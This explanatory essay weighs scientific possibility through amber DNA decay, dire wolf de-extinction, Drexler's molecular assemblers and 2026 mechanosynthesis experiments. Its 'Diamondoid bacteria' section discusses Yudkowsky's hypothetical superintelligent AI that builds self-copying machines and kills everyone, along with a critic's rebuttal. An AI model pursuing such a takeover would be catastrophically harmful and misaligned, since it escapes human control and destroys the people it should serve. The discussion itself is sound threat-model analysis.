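There were good reasons to expect amber to preserve DNA unusually well. Resin seemed to dry an insect out quickly and seal it off. Discover's *No DNA From Dinosaurs?* describes a test by Jeffrey Bada, Svante Pääbo and colleagues, who used the breakdown of the amino acid aspartic acid to gauge decay. Fossils in which about a tenth of it had broken down never contained ancient DNA, and the dinosaur bones that had supposedly yielded DNA were in too poor a state. Insects in amber showed almost no breakdown, even after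 130 million years. This supported the claims of DNA from amber, but only indirectly, because the test measured an amino acid rather than DNA.

The reports of DNA were weaker evidence than they looked because they relied on the polymerase chain reaction, which can copy a stray molecule from a modern insect or a researcher's skin as well as it copies ancient DNA. The reaction doubles a chosen stretch of DNA in every cycle, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. A positive result was therefore quite likely even if the amber held no ancient DNA, which kept the likelihood ratio low until other laboratories could repeat the work. The supposed dinosaur DNA from bones was probably a mixture of human and chicken DNA, according to The Conversation's *Moa bones reveal DNA half-life but Jurassic Park remains fiction*.

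Nobody managed to repeat the amber results. Jeremy Austin and colleagues at the Natural History Museum in London tried to extract DNA from 15 bees and flies in amber, including the kind of stingless bee that had started the excitement, but found none. They suspected that the earlier results came from contamination, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists fail to extract fossil DNA* (1997).

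Penney, Wadsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Absence of Ancient DNA in Sub-Fossil Insect Inclusions*, gave the idea a much easier test by looking for DNA in two bees preserved in copal, resin that has not yet turned into amber. One bee was less than 60 years old and the other about 10,600. The team sequenced whatever DNA they could extract, rather than copying chosen stretches, and found no convincing trace of bee DNA in either. *DNA from resin-embedded organisms* points out that resin this young has not been through any extreme conditions that might explain the loss.

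A few later attempts did better. Modi, Vergata and colleagues (2021), in *Successful extraction of insect DNA from recent copal inclusions*, used methods designed for ancient DNA to recover a very small amount from one fly in copal about 3,500 years old. So resin doesn't always destroy DNA within a few decades, but a fly from the time of the last tyrannosaurs would be almost 19,000 times as old.

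In the newest experiment, described in *Resin does not safeguard insect DNA during early decay*, Peris, Cardoso and colleagues (2026) tested whether resin protects DNA at all. They killed fruit flies and flour beetles, put some in fresh pine resin and left others to dry in air, then measured the DNA in three insects of each kind after 1, 3, 7 and 30 days. The DNA vanished about equally fast in both conditions, mostly within three days, and one of the two fly genes they tracked seemed to vanish faster in resin. From fitted curves, they estimated that the insects' genes had half-lives of about 6 to 39 hours. Decay must slow down later, or the fly in copal would have had no DNA left. The experiment used only one species of pine and doesn't show how long the last traces can survive.

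Peris and colleagues also scanned the insects with X-rays. After 30 days, the muscles of the flies in resin still had nearly their original shape, while those of the air-dried flies had shrivelled. But the DNA in the resin flies was no better preserved than that in the air-dried flies. We can therefore infer very little about an insect's DNA from how perfect it looks in amber, just as we can infer little about whether van Inwagen's glassy lump is iron from how it looks.

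### The moa bones and the 521-year half-life

These failures might all be bad luck with particular samples. A decay rate would give a more general reason to expect failure, but until 2012 nobody had shown a clear rate for DNA in buried bones, because it decays so differently in fossils from different places.

Morten Allentoft, Michael Bunce and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying leg bones of 158 moa from three sites within 5 kilometres of one another on New Zealand's South Island. Radiocarbon dating showed the bones were about 600 to 7,800 years old. The team measured the number of remaining copies of one stretch of mitochondrial DNA, the small separate genome in a cell's energy-producing parts. The number fell exponentially with age, halving every 521 years on average.

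People often quote 521 years as the half-life of DNA, but it applies to a fragment 242 letters long, in bone, at an average burial temperature of 13.1 °C. A fragment survives only if every link in it survives, so longer fragments disappear faster. If each link has a chance k of breaking per year, the half-life of a fragment with L letters is

half-life = ln 2 / (k × L)

For the moa bones, k is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about one chance in 180,000 each year. With L = 242, this gives the half-life of 521 years. Allentoft's team found that DNA from the cell nucleus, which holds nearly all of an animal's genes, decays at least twice as fast.

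Sixty-six million years is about 127,000 half-lives of 521 years, so about 1 in 10³⁸⁰⁰⁰ DNA fragments would be left. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each atom were a moa DNA fragment, the last would be gone after about 140,000 years.

Age explained only about 40% of the variation between the moa bones, so the rate for any one fossil is very uncertain. Earlier estimates, based on laboratory measurements of DNA in an acidic solution, had overestimated the rate in the bones by a factor of almost 400. Even if amber slowed decay by another factor of 400, over 300 half-lives would have passed, and the surviving fraction would be about 1 in 10⁹⁵.

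Amber probably makes DNA less likely to survive, since it holds insects instead of bones. In the comparison of remains in *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments*, DNA in pinned museum insects breaks about 17 times as fast per letter as DNA in moa bones.

### Colder burials and shorter fragments

Cold slows the reactions that break DNA, and modern sequencing machines can read pieces much shorter than 242 letters. About 30 letters is the practical minimum, because geneticists can't reliably tell where a shorter piece belongs. The table gives the most favourable case, 30-letter fragments of mitochondrial DNA. The half-lives in the first four rows come from the moa study, and the one in the last row comes from using its formula with a lower temperature.

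| Burial temperature | Half-life of a 30-letter fragment | Half-lives in 66 million years | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 500 years | 132,000 | 1 in 10³⁹'⁷⁰⁰ |
| 15 °C | 3,000 years | 22,000 | 1 in 10⁶'⁶⁰⁰ |
| 5 °C | 20,000 years | 3,300 | 1 in 10⁹⁹⁰ |
| −5 °C | 158,000 years | 418 | 1 in 10¹²⁶ |
| −17 °C | 2.3 million years | 28 | 1 in 300 million |

Dinosaur DNA would be lost even at −5 °C, the coldest case that Allentoft's team modelled. In an article for The Conversation, the team writes that every link between the DNA's letters would be broken after 6.8 million years at that temperature. This figure assumes that damage builds up linearly. With exponential decay, about a third of the links would still hold at that point, and one in 20,000 would hold even after 66 million years. The park still couldn't recreate a dinosaur from them, because the order of a genome can't be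 worked out from isolated pairs of letters.

The moa team took the formula's dependence on temperature from laboratory measurements at 45 to 80 °C, so every row extrapolates to temperatures well below those measured directly. Comparisons between real climates at least support the prediction that DNA decays faster in warmer places. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* estimates that DNA there decays about 14 times faster than in Greenland and Alaska, and that over 99.9% of fragments would be shorter than 30 letters after about 5,300 years.

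### The oldest DNA so far

The best test of the rate at low temperatures comes from northern Greenland. Kjær, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *A 2-million-year-old ecosystem in Greenland uncovered by environmental DNA*, identified DNA from poplars, birches, reindeer, hares and mastodons (extinct relatives of elephants) in frozen sediment. The average temperature at the site is −17 °C. Using the moa rate, they calculated that fragments averaging 50 letters could survive there for two million years if the ground stayed frozen. The find therefore roughly matches the moa rate, although clay minerals that bind DNA probably also helped preserve it.

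The DNA from Greenland sediment is still the oldest found. *Assessing the feasibility of machine learning for ancient DNA age prediction* (2026) puts the oldest DNA at about two million years for sediment and about 1.3 million for an individual organism. A find announced in June 2026, which included mammoth DNA, came from frozen squirrel droppings up to 700,000 years old in Canada's Yukon, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Dug Through Ancient Squirrel Poop And Found a Huge Surprise* (2026). The last tyrannosaurs are 33 times as old as the Greenland sediment.

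The chemistry of decay alone does not rule out surviving dinosaur DNA. In the bottom row of the table, where a dinosaur has stayed at −17 °C since it died, one 30-letter fragment in 300 million survives, and a large animal starts with enormous numbers of copies. To rule out survival, we also need to know that the ground has been too warm at some point since the dinosaurs died. Forests grew near both poles about 50 million years ago, and the great Antarctic ice sheet formed only about 34 million years ago. If a dinosaur spent the 32 million years before that at 5 °C, its DNA would have gone through 1,600 half-lives before the freeze. Many fossils have also been deep underground, where rock is warmer. The premise that the ground was too warm looks very safe for every dinosaur anyone has found, but it rests on geological evidence rather than a law of nature.

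### A dinosaur genome without dinosaur DNA

Because DNA decays, a living dinosaur can't be made from surviving dinosaur DNA. A living dinosaur is still physically possible, since dinosaurs lived for over 150 million years. A molecule with a tyrannosaur's exact DNA sequence would break no physical law today. But nobody knows the sequence, and a genome of a billion letters has about 10 to the power of 600 million possible sequences, so guessing won't work.

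Ruling out the outcome would require ruling out every other way of learning the sequence. One possible way starts with birds, which are living dinosaurs. Geneticists can compare the same gene across many living species and work out which ancestral letters would explain today's letters with the fewest or likeliest changes. In 2004 Mathieu Blanchette, David Haussler and colleagues did this for a stretch of about a million letters from an early placental mammal, and estimated from simulations that about 98% of the letters were right. In 2002 Belinda Chang and colleagues inferred a light-sensitive eye protein of the last common ancestor of birds and crocodiles, which probably lived about 250 million years ago. They had cells produce the protein, and it responded to light.

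An accuracy of 98% still means 20 million wrong letters in a billion. The method also recovers only the common ancestors of living species, and *Tyrannosaurus* was on a side branch that left no descendants. Changes that happened only on that branch left no trace in any living genome, so better computers couldn't recover them. The method might eventually give a rough genome for the last common ancestor of all living birds, which was technically a dinosaur.

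Proteins are another source of genetic information, because a protein's sequence reveals most of the sequence of its gene, and some proteins outlast DNA. In 2025 researchers reported protein sequences from the tooth enamel of a rhinoceros more than 20 million years old. Peris and colleagues mention amino acids from Late Cretaceous feathers in amber, but once amino acids have separated, their order in the protein is lost. Enamel contains only a handful of proteins, so even perfectly preserved dinosaur enamel would reveal only a tiny part of the genome.

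### The dire wolf pups

A biologist could also change a living animal to resemble an extinct one. In 2015 Bhart-Anjan Bhullar, Arhat Abzhanov and colleagues used chemicals to block two signalling proteins in chick embryos, without editing any genes. The bones that normally form a beak grew to look more like the snout of an early dinosaur.

Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, has gone much further with mammals. In April 2025 it announced three pups that it called dire wolves, after a large North American canid that died out more than 10,000 years ago. The company had read dire wolf DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull, ages at which DNA often survives. It then edited grey wolf cells and cloned pups from them. On 1 December 2026 it announced two more pups, identical twins made by the same process (Takahashi, 2026, *Colossal Biosciences announces birth of two more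 dire wolves*). Of the company's 20 edits, 15 copy ancient gene variants.

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026) objects in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux "dire wolves"* that grey wolves and dire wolves differ at about 12 million letters of DNA, so he calls the animals grey wolves with a few changes to their appearance. Twenty edits is one for every 600,000 differences. Many of those differences probably have no effect, so the count alone doesn't show how close the pups are to a dire wolf, but nobody knows which few matter most.

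The canid specialists of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) rejected the name "dire wolf" within two weeks of the first announcement. The IUCN Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) states that the three animals "are not dire wolves" and are not adequate stand-ins for them. The group saw no evidence that the pups differ from grey wolves in the ways dire wolves did, and pointed out that nobody knows much about how dire wolves looked and behaved. The problem would be worse for a dinosaur, since there would be no genome to copy and only bones, footprints and a few feathers to compare the result with.

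Colossal defends the name as "functional de-extinction", which means roughly that the animal has key traits of the lost species. Nield (2026) reports in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction* that Andrew Davinack and Charlotte Daniels reject this. They argue that a species is a continuous line of populations with a shared history, and that extinction ends the line, so even a highly accurate genome would not restore it. They see more promise in preserved cells or embryos, which keep some biological continuity.

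Scientists have brought back an extinct animal once. They took cells from the last Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, before she died in 2000. In 2003 a surrogate goat gave birth to her clone, which had malformed lungs and died within minutes. The geneticist Adam Rutherford calls de-extinction a con but accepts this case. In *Dire wolves remain very extinct* (2025), he reasons that the clone belonged to the same species because its genome was nearly identical to the donor's.

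Rutherford's test and Davinack and Daniels's test give the same result for the ibex but could give different results for a dinosaur. If someone somehow built a tyrannosaur with the right genome, it would pass a test based on the genome and fail one based on unbroken descent. Requiring descent affects what the animal is called but doesn't make it harder to build. In Crichton's novel, the chief geneticist, Henry Wu, accepts something similar when he tells the park's owner that they have made only a version of the past.

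## Molecular assemblers: a dispute about possibility and the experiments of 2026

In Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a company in the Nevada desert loses control of swarms of microscopic robots that reproduce, learn and hunt. The story draws on a proposal by the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who argued in the 1980s that tiny machines he called assemblers could build almost anything out of individual molecules, including copies of themselves.

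People who argue about assemblers often talk past each other, because the idea combines four claims:

- Steering: a machine can make a chosen chemical reaction happen at a chosen spot by holding the molecules in position.
- General building: one such machine could make most of the things that chemistry allows.
- Self-copying: the machine could make another machine like itself.
- Spreading: the copies could live off the open environment and multiply there.

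Machines cannot spread without copying themselves, and Drexler's machines need steering for everything they do. But a machine could copy itself without being a general builder, as a bacterium does, and a general builder might be unable to copy itself because it cannot make one of its own parts.

### Drexler's assemblers

Chemists usually mix reactive molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed in 1981 that a machine could instead hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen places, a process now called mechanosynthesis. A molecule that may react at any of a dozen similar sites in a flask can reach only the site in front of it when a rigid arm holds it.

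The arm has to be stiff because heat makes everything shake. If the arm behaves like a spring with stiffness s, its tip typically strays from its target by

x = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. On a silicon surface, neighbouring atoms can be as little as 0.24 nanometres apart, so a tip that strays more than 0.12 nanometres toward the neighbour will probably react with the wrong atom. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre has an x of 0.064 nanometres and strays that far about 3% of the time. An arm ten times as stiff does so about twice in a billion tries. This is one reason Drexler wanted to build with diamond and similar materials.

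Drexler presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, says Drexler promised manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality, and the settlement of the solar system in the first book.

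*Nanosystems* replaced the free-floating assembler with a factory that could fit on a desk. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that the factory would follow data files, like a 3D printer, and position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres. Drexler suggested that such factories could make everything modern industry makes, and more. He also expected them to be fast, because a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

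### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a machine that floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there would be over 68 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals lasted. The book popularized the name "grey goo" for self-copying machines that escape and consume the living world.

The same arithmetic applies to bacteria. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, and some species can divide every 20 minutes when food is plentiful. At that rate, the descendants of a single cell would outweigh the Earth after 44 hours. This has not happened in the more than three billion years that bacteria have existed, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. We can therefore infer little from doubling times about what a self-copying machine could do outside the bottle.

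Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to estimate what would limit such machines. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) lists how fast they could travel, how much energy and which chemical elements they would need, how well living things would resist them, and how much heat they would give off. He considered people's readiness to stop them the most important limit.

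The heat limit is the easiest to check. Freitas assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into machines would take about 100 megajoules, nearly all of which would end up as heat. Life on Earth contains very roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms of dry matter, so converting all of it would release about 10²³ joules. If this took two days, the machines would give off heat at nearly five times the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. Freitas calculated that a spread slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months, and that a faster one would be easier to detect. The heat limit rules out a two-day conversion but not a slower one, which would still be a catastrophe.

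The swarms in Crichton's *Prey* fail a simpler check, because they fly too fast for their size. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* notes that the novel had become part of the policy debate and refers readers to a sceptical review in which Freeman Dyson pointed out that air is as thick as syrup to a very small flyer. He put the top speed of a microscopic robot at about a tenth of an inch per second. This rules out the chases in the novel, but wind could still spread the machines, as it carries bacteria and spores across oceans. Dyson did not think self-copying machines impossible, and in a 1972 lecture quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), he assumed that people would learn to build them in the twenty-first century.

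The physicist Richard Jones raised a more general objection in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*. Evolution has had billions of years to adapt life to a microscopic world where everything shakes and surfaces stick together. Grey goo would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is, and Jones would be very surprised if anyone could make such a thing. His expectation is reasonable, but no physical law guarantees it, and the example of invasive species weakens it somewhat. Rabbits overran Australia because few predators and diseases there could hold them back, even though they were not better than the native animals at everything.

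Drexler came to regard free-living replicators as unnecessary. A desktop factory that needs special chemicals and outside instructions can't multiply in a forest, even if it can make another factory. His plan therefore doesn't involve machines that spread on their own, but somebody else might still build one to do so. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports Freitas's conclusion that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for an end to such research, was not reassured.

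### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. Smalley credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in the field. But in *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers couldn't work. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, he wrote, so a machine would need a separate finger to control each of them. The fingers are also made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

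In 2003 Drexler replied in an open letter, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published with three further letters. He denied ever having proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose own bonds would keep its other atoms in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

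Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that assemblers using anything like enzymes would need water, and that nothing made in water can go far beyond "the meat and bone of biology", so they couldn't make steel or a silicon crystal. Assemblers that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

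Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning arms would keep the molecules apart until bringing them together to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If an arrangement gave the wrong product, engineers would change the position, the molecules or the target. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer.

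In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He wrote that chemistry is as subtle as love, and that you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the better of the argument about fingers, since a machine that holds a molecule by one end doesn't need to hold each of its atoms. Smalley's closing argument is much stronger because it concerns how many reactions work and how often, which neither man could settle by letter. But Smalley then drew two conclusions that don't follow. He took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea couldn't work. He also described the frightened essays that Houston schoolchildren had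 written about nanobots and assured readers that there would be no such monster. His doubts about steering and general building don't rule out other kinds of self-copying machine, since bacteria already copy themselves.

### What living cells prove

An existence proof is a real thing that already does what a scenario requires. Biology supplies one for three of the four claims. Ribosomes steer reactions by holding each amino acid against the end of a growing protein and attaching it in the order that a gene specifies. Bacteria copy themselves. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, air and water, spread so widely that the oxygen they produced built up in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago. The fourth claim, general building, has no living example, since no organism makes steel.

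These examples show that no law of nature forbids steering, self-copying or spreading. But the machines in them are soft and work in water, so this proof applies to Drexler's factories only if they share the features that make cells work. Similarly, a bird proves that something heavier than air can fly, but not that a craft with rigid wings can carry passengers.

Jones thinks they lack some of the most important ones. Cells use the constant shaking of molecules to move their parts around and the stickiness of surfaces to make those parts assemble themselves. A machine with rigid gears has to overcome both. Jones sees no fundamental conflict with physical law in Drexler's approach, but considers it the least likely route to deliver results. He grants that such machines are physically possible but doubts that they are technically feasible, in the sense of those terms used for Gödel's universe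 and Niven's ring.

Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov had shown that an enzyme can work in nearly dry organic solvents, even at 100 °C. This gives the dry route a little support from biology, though an enzyme in a solvent is very different from a rigid arm in a vacuum.

Drexler and Jones disagree less about where to start than their quarrel over diamond suggests. Open Philanthropy lists both among those who expect more progress from the soft route, which starts with biological materials such as proteins. It describes Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, as more enthusiastic about the hard route, which involves using microscopes to place atoms one at a time.

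### Waiting for an experiment

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes how a committee responded to the US Congress's request for an expert judgment. The committee was asked to assess whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. This is a much less ambitious idea than a molecular assembler, because self-assembling molecules arrange themselves. The committee therefore split the question in two and considered manufacturing by chemistry at chosen sites separately.

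The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the report's conclusions. The committee that wrote the report found it very difficult to predict how reliable such manufacturing systems would be, knew of no experiments that would support a prediction, and recommended doing some. Foresight, which Drexler had co-founded, took this as encouragement. The committee neither endorsed general-purpose molecular manufacturing nor ruled it out. That seems right, since the claim that it was possible rested almost entirely on calculations.

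Moriarty had made the same complaint in a public debate in Nottingham in 2005. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that nobody had done a mechanosynthesis experiment, not even the basic step of pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. He later tried to work on diamond with Freitas and Ralph Merkle, another long-standing advocate of assemblers, but gave up after about ten months because diamond surfaces were so hard to image.

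His group then switched to silicon. The Nottingham researchers look back on this work in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026). At about 5 kelvin, they flipped pairs of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other using only the force from a microscope's tip, but a neighbouring pair always flipped too. With copper, they found that the direction of approach can decide the product. Pushing a third atom sideways into a pair always produced a straight line of three, while lowering it from above produced a compact triangle.

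Other groups had gone further. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto, Oscar Custance and colleagues swapped silicon atoms on a tip with tin atoms on a surface, one at a time and at room temperature, and wrote patterns with them. In 2017 two groups used a tip to put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon. So some kinds of steering were established before 2026, though each method worked only for a particular combination of materials.

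### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

The newest results come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. The company modifies the scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp probe over a surface and measures a tiny electric current that depends on the distance between them. Users usually can't be sure which atoms are at the end of the probe, which makes chemistry with it unpredictable.

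Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed the arrangement. Their probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon, and the sharp points are tall molecules standing on the opposite surface. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage for a body and two carbon atoms on top, capped by an iodine atom. Passing the probe over a molecule produces an image of the probe. Removing the cap turns the molecule into a chemical tool. In their first test, the researchers used an uncapped molecule to pull a chosen hydrogen atom off the probe. This worked in 27 of 28 trials, with no voltage applied during the reaction.

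*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the next experiment, which added material. The team worked at 4 kelvin on hydrogen-coated silicon and used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, which left two reactive silicon atoms side by side. With the voltage off, they then brought an uncapped molecule closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres until something changed. The molecule's two carbon atoms bonded to the silicon, broke away from the cage as the researchers pulled back, and settled as a bridge between the two reactive sites.

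The team repeated this to draw an X from nine such units. They also placed a second pair of carbon atoms on top of a first, forming a new carbon-carbon bond and a chain of four atoms. The table shows how often each step of one building sequence produced the intended result.

| Step | On target | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
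| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one unit into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other unit as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Of the 351 attempts, 24 went wrong. In nine of those, the tool picked up a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon behind.

These figures depend heavily on how the site is prepared. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without a hydrogen coat or prepared sites. It left its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. To pull out silicon atoms deliberately, the researchers designed a new tool. They replaced the germanium atom that holds the two carbon atoms with a carbon atom, which makes a stronger bond, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a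 silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin. These 163 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

These experiments refute the strongest version of Smalley's closing argument, that mechanical positioning will mostly give the wrong reaction. For a few reactions, positioning gives the right result more than 80% of the time, without water or enzymes. Smalley was right that the details of the chemistry matter a great deal, since the same tool failed nearly half the time on a different surface. His short list now has a few proven entries, and the redesigned tool suggests that chemists can add more, but nobody knows how many.

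### How good the evidence is

The researchers cannot see the carbon atoms directly, so they infer what they have made from microscope images. Alonso Perez and colleagues explain how such images can mislead. In 2013 another team reported that it had imaged the weak hydrogen bonds between molecules, and the Nottingham group saw similar bright lines in its own images. A year later, researchers in Finland and the Netherlands found that such lines also appear between atoms that are not bonded. The lines appear because the molecule at the end of the microscope's tip bends as it passes.

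Cowie and colleagues rely on more than one image. After the tool has lost its carbon, it produces a different kind of image, and a fresh molecule then gives a second view of the site. The images of the two-carbon unit match simulated ones, and researchers at the company have made the same structure another way, from acetylene gas. The evidence for the four-carbon chain is somewhat weaker. Nobody had reported the chain before, so there was no other sample to compare it with, and the simulated image contains a detail that the real images lack. The team attributes the missing detail to limited resolution.

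The company also has a strong interest in the result. Blue and colleagues state that they all work or have worked for CBN Nano Technologies, which wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents. The underlying data are not public because the company regards them as its intellectual property, though academics can ask for more. The company's parent, the Canadian Bank Note Company, and the Canadian government paid for the work. Freitas and Merkle, who have defended assemblers for decades, are named on the papers and, with colleagues, on a patent the company owns, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*.

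These interests are a stronger reason to want another laboratory to repeat the work than to disbelieve it, since the papers report failures as well as successes, and a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to invent a success rate of 54%. The interests matter more when judging broader statements. A biography of the co-author Damian Allis, in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, presents the results as resolving a question of feasibility. That is fair for steering, but the experiments did not test the other three claims.

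### From one reaction to a factory

The success rates in the table would be far too low for a factory. Carrying out all four steps in a row would produce the intended eight-carbon pattern about 70% of the time. With a hundred steps at 93% each, about one attempt in a thousand would be free of errors. A bacterium contains several billion carbon atoms, so a machine of similar size would need billions of steps even if each step placed two atoms.

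Cells manage this because they tolerate some mistakes and correct others. A ribosome inserts a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand, and most proteins with one mistake still work. When cells copy DNA, enzymes check and repair the new strand until only about one letter in a billion is wrong. The Ottawa team has begun to do something similar. When one of their silicon removals left a stray atom on the surface, they saw it in the image and removed it with another tool.

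Speed is another gap. At the million reactions per second that Drexler predicted, one arm would take about an hour to place as many carbon atoms as a bacterium contains. At an illustrative rate of one placement per minute, it would take more than 7,000 years. Many arms could work at once, but someone would first have to build them.

Self-copying is even further off. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, planned a factory built from the same kind of diamond-like parts that it could produce. It now describes that goal in the past tense, although it also mentions a detailed development plan from 2025. The equipment in Ottawa makes none of its own parts. Chemists synthesize the tool molecules in the ordinary way, and each molecule carries only one load of carbon. The silicon probes are made by the lithography and etching that chipmakers use, then heated to 1,200 °C.

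*Mechanosynthesis*, an essay in the cryonics publication Biostasis, lists similar missing capabilities: reloading the tools, building longer and branched structures, running many operations at once, and getting the same results in an independent laboratory. Cryonics is the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, and Biostasis hopes that molecular machines will one day repair their brains, so its caution counts for more than its enthusiasm. Alonso Perez and colleagues add that atomically precise manufacturing would need a system that makes decisions automatically, from recognizing what is in an image to choosing what to do next.

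The new results should substantially raise confidence in self-copying factories only among people who had seriously doubted steering. If such a factory needs steering, then once steering is certain, the factory's probability is its earlier probability divided by the earlier probability of steering. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two people each gave the factory a 5% chance. The one who had given steering a 50% chance should now give the factory 10%, while the one who had given steering 95% should give it only about 5.3%.

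### Diamondoid bacteria

Yudkowsky, despite his warnings about reasoning from fiction, has often used a scenario of this kind to explain why advanced artificial intelligence might be dangerous. In a 2022 essay, an AI far more capable than any person has laboratories make proteins for it, uses them to build a first tiny factory, and eventually produces "diamondoid bacteria", machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone. He offers this as a minimum, because he thinks a more intelligent being would probably find something better. The scenario needs three of the four claims, but not general building.

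In 2023 a computational physicist published a long critique of the idea. The critic wrote that "diamondoid bacteria" was not a scientific term and that real research on building with diamond had consisted almost entirely of simulations. In one simulation, a proposed tool failed to leave its carbon on the surface four times out of five. Researchers had not managed to place even a few carbon atoms on diamond, Moriarty had abandoned his experiments, and the critic found hardly any publications after 2013. The critic called the field fairly dead and guessed that, at the current rate of research, molecular factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

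The critic underestimated how much work was going on. Allis had joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and Canadian Bank Note bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. A company that hopes to sell its results may publish little whether its experiments succeed or fail, so the silence after 2013 was weak evidence of failure. But the critic had also suggested that the theorists might have found something useful if they had studied silicon as well as diamond. The method worked on silicon, and nobody in Ottawa has reported placing carbon on diamond.

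The new results don't affect the critique's objections to the later claims. A diamond machine in the open would have to collect its own carbon, find energy, move around, and keep its reactive tools from sticking to one another. Sunlight and air could supply the energy and the carbon, as they do for algae, so physical law doesn't exclude such a machine. But the Ottawa tools work only in an extremely good vacuum, because in air an uncapped tool would react with stray molecules almost at once. A machine that operated outdoors would need to build inside a sealed chamber and bring in raw materials without letting in anything else.

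Showing that diamond machines are impossible would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Some defenders of Yudkowsky's argument point out that engineered microbes could do similar harm, and that the scenario only illustrates what a far more capable mind might do. This is a fair reply from people whose worry never depended on diamond machines, but anyone who became worried partly because of them should be less worried if they are impossible.

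Yudkowsky and the critic also disagree about how quickly an AI could get through the missing steps. The critic, who considered only the next decade or so and assumed no sudden explosion in AI abilities, expected slow laboratory work to limit any gain from faster thinking. Some of that work is now automated. Alonso Perez and colleagues describe systems that have learned by trial and error to pull single molecules out of a layer and to move silver atoms exactly where experimenters want them. It is still uncertain how much of the trial and error a better theorist could skip. Blue and colleagues had calculated the strengths of the two bonds that could break when the tool pulls away from the silicon, but the strengths were too close for them to predict confidently which one would.

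## H. G. Wells's atomic bombs: how often fiction has been right

Anyone who doubts a scenario like Drexler's is likely to hear that science fiction has been right before. The usual example is H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), which described aircraft dropping atomic bombs on Berlin 31 years before the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

### The bombs in the novel

In the novel, a young scientist named Holsten sets off atomic disintegration in a speck of bismuth in 1933. The speck explodes into a radioactive gas, which decays within days and leaves gold. Practical uses take another twenty years. A world war breaks out in 1956, and both sides use atomic bombs. The surviving leaders then set up a world government.

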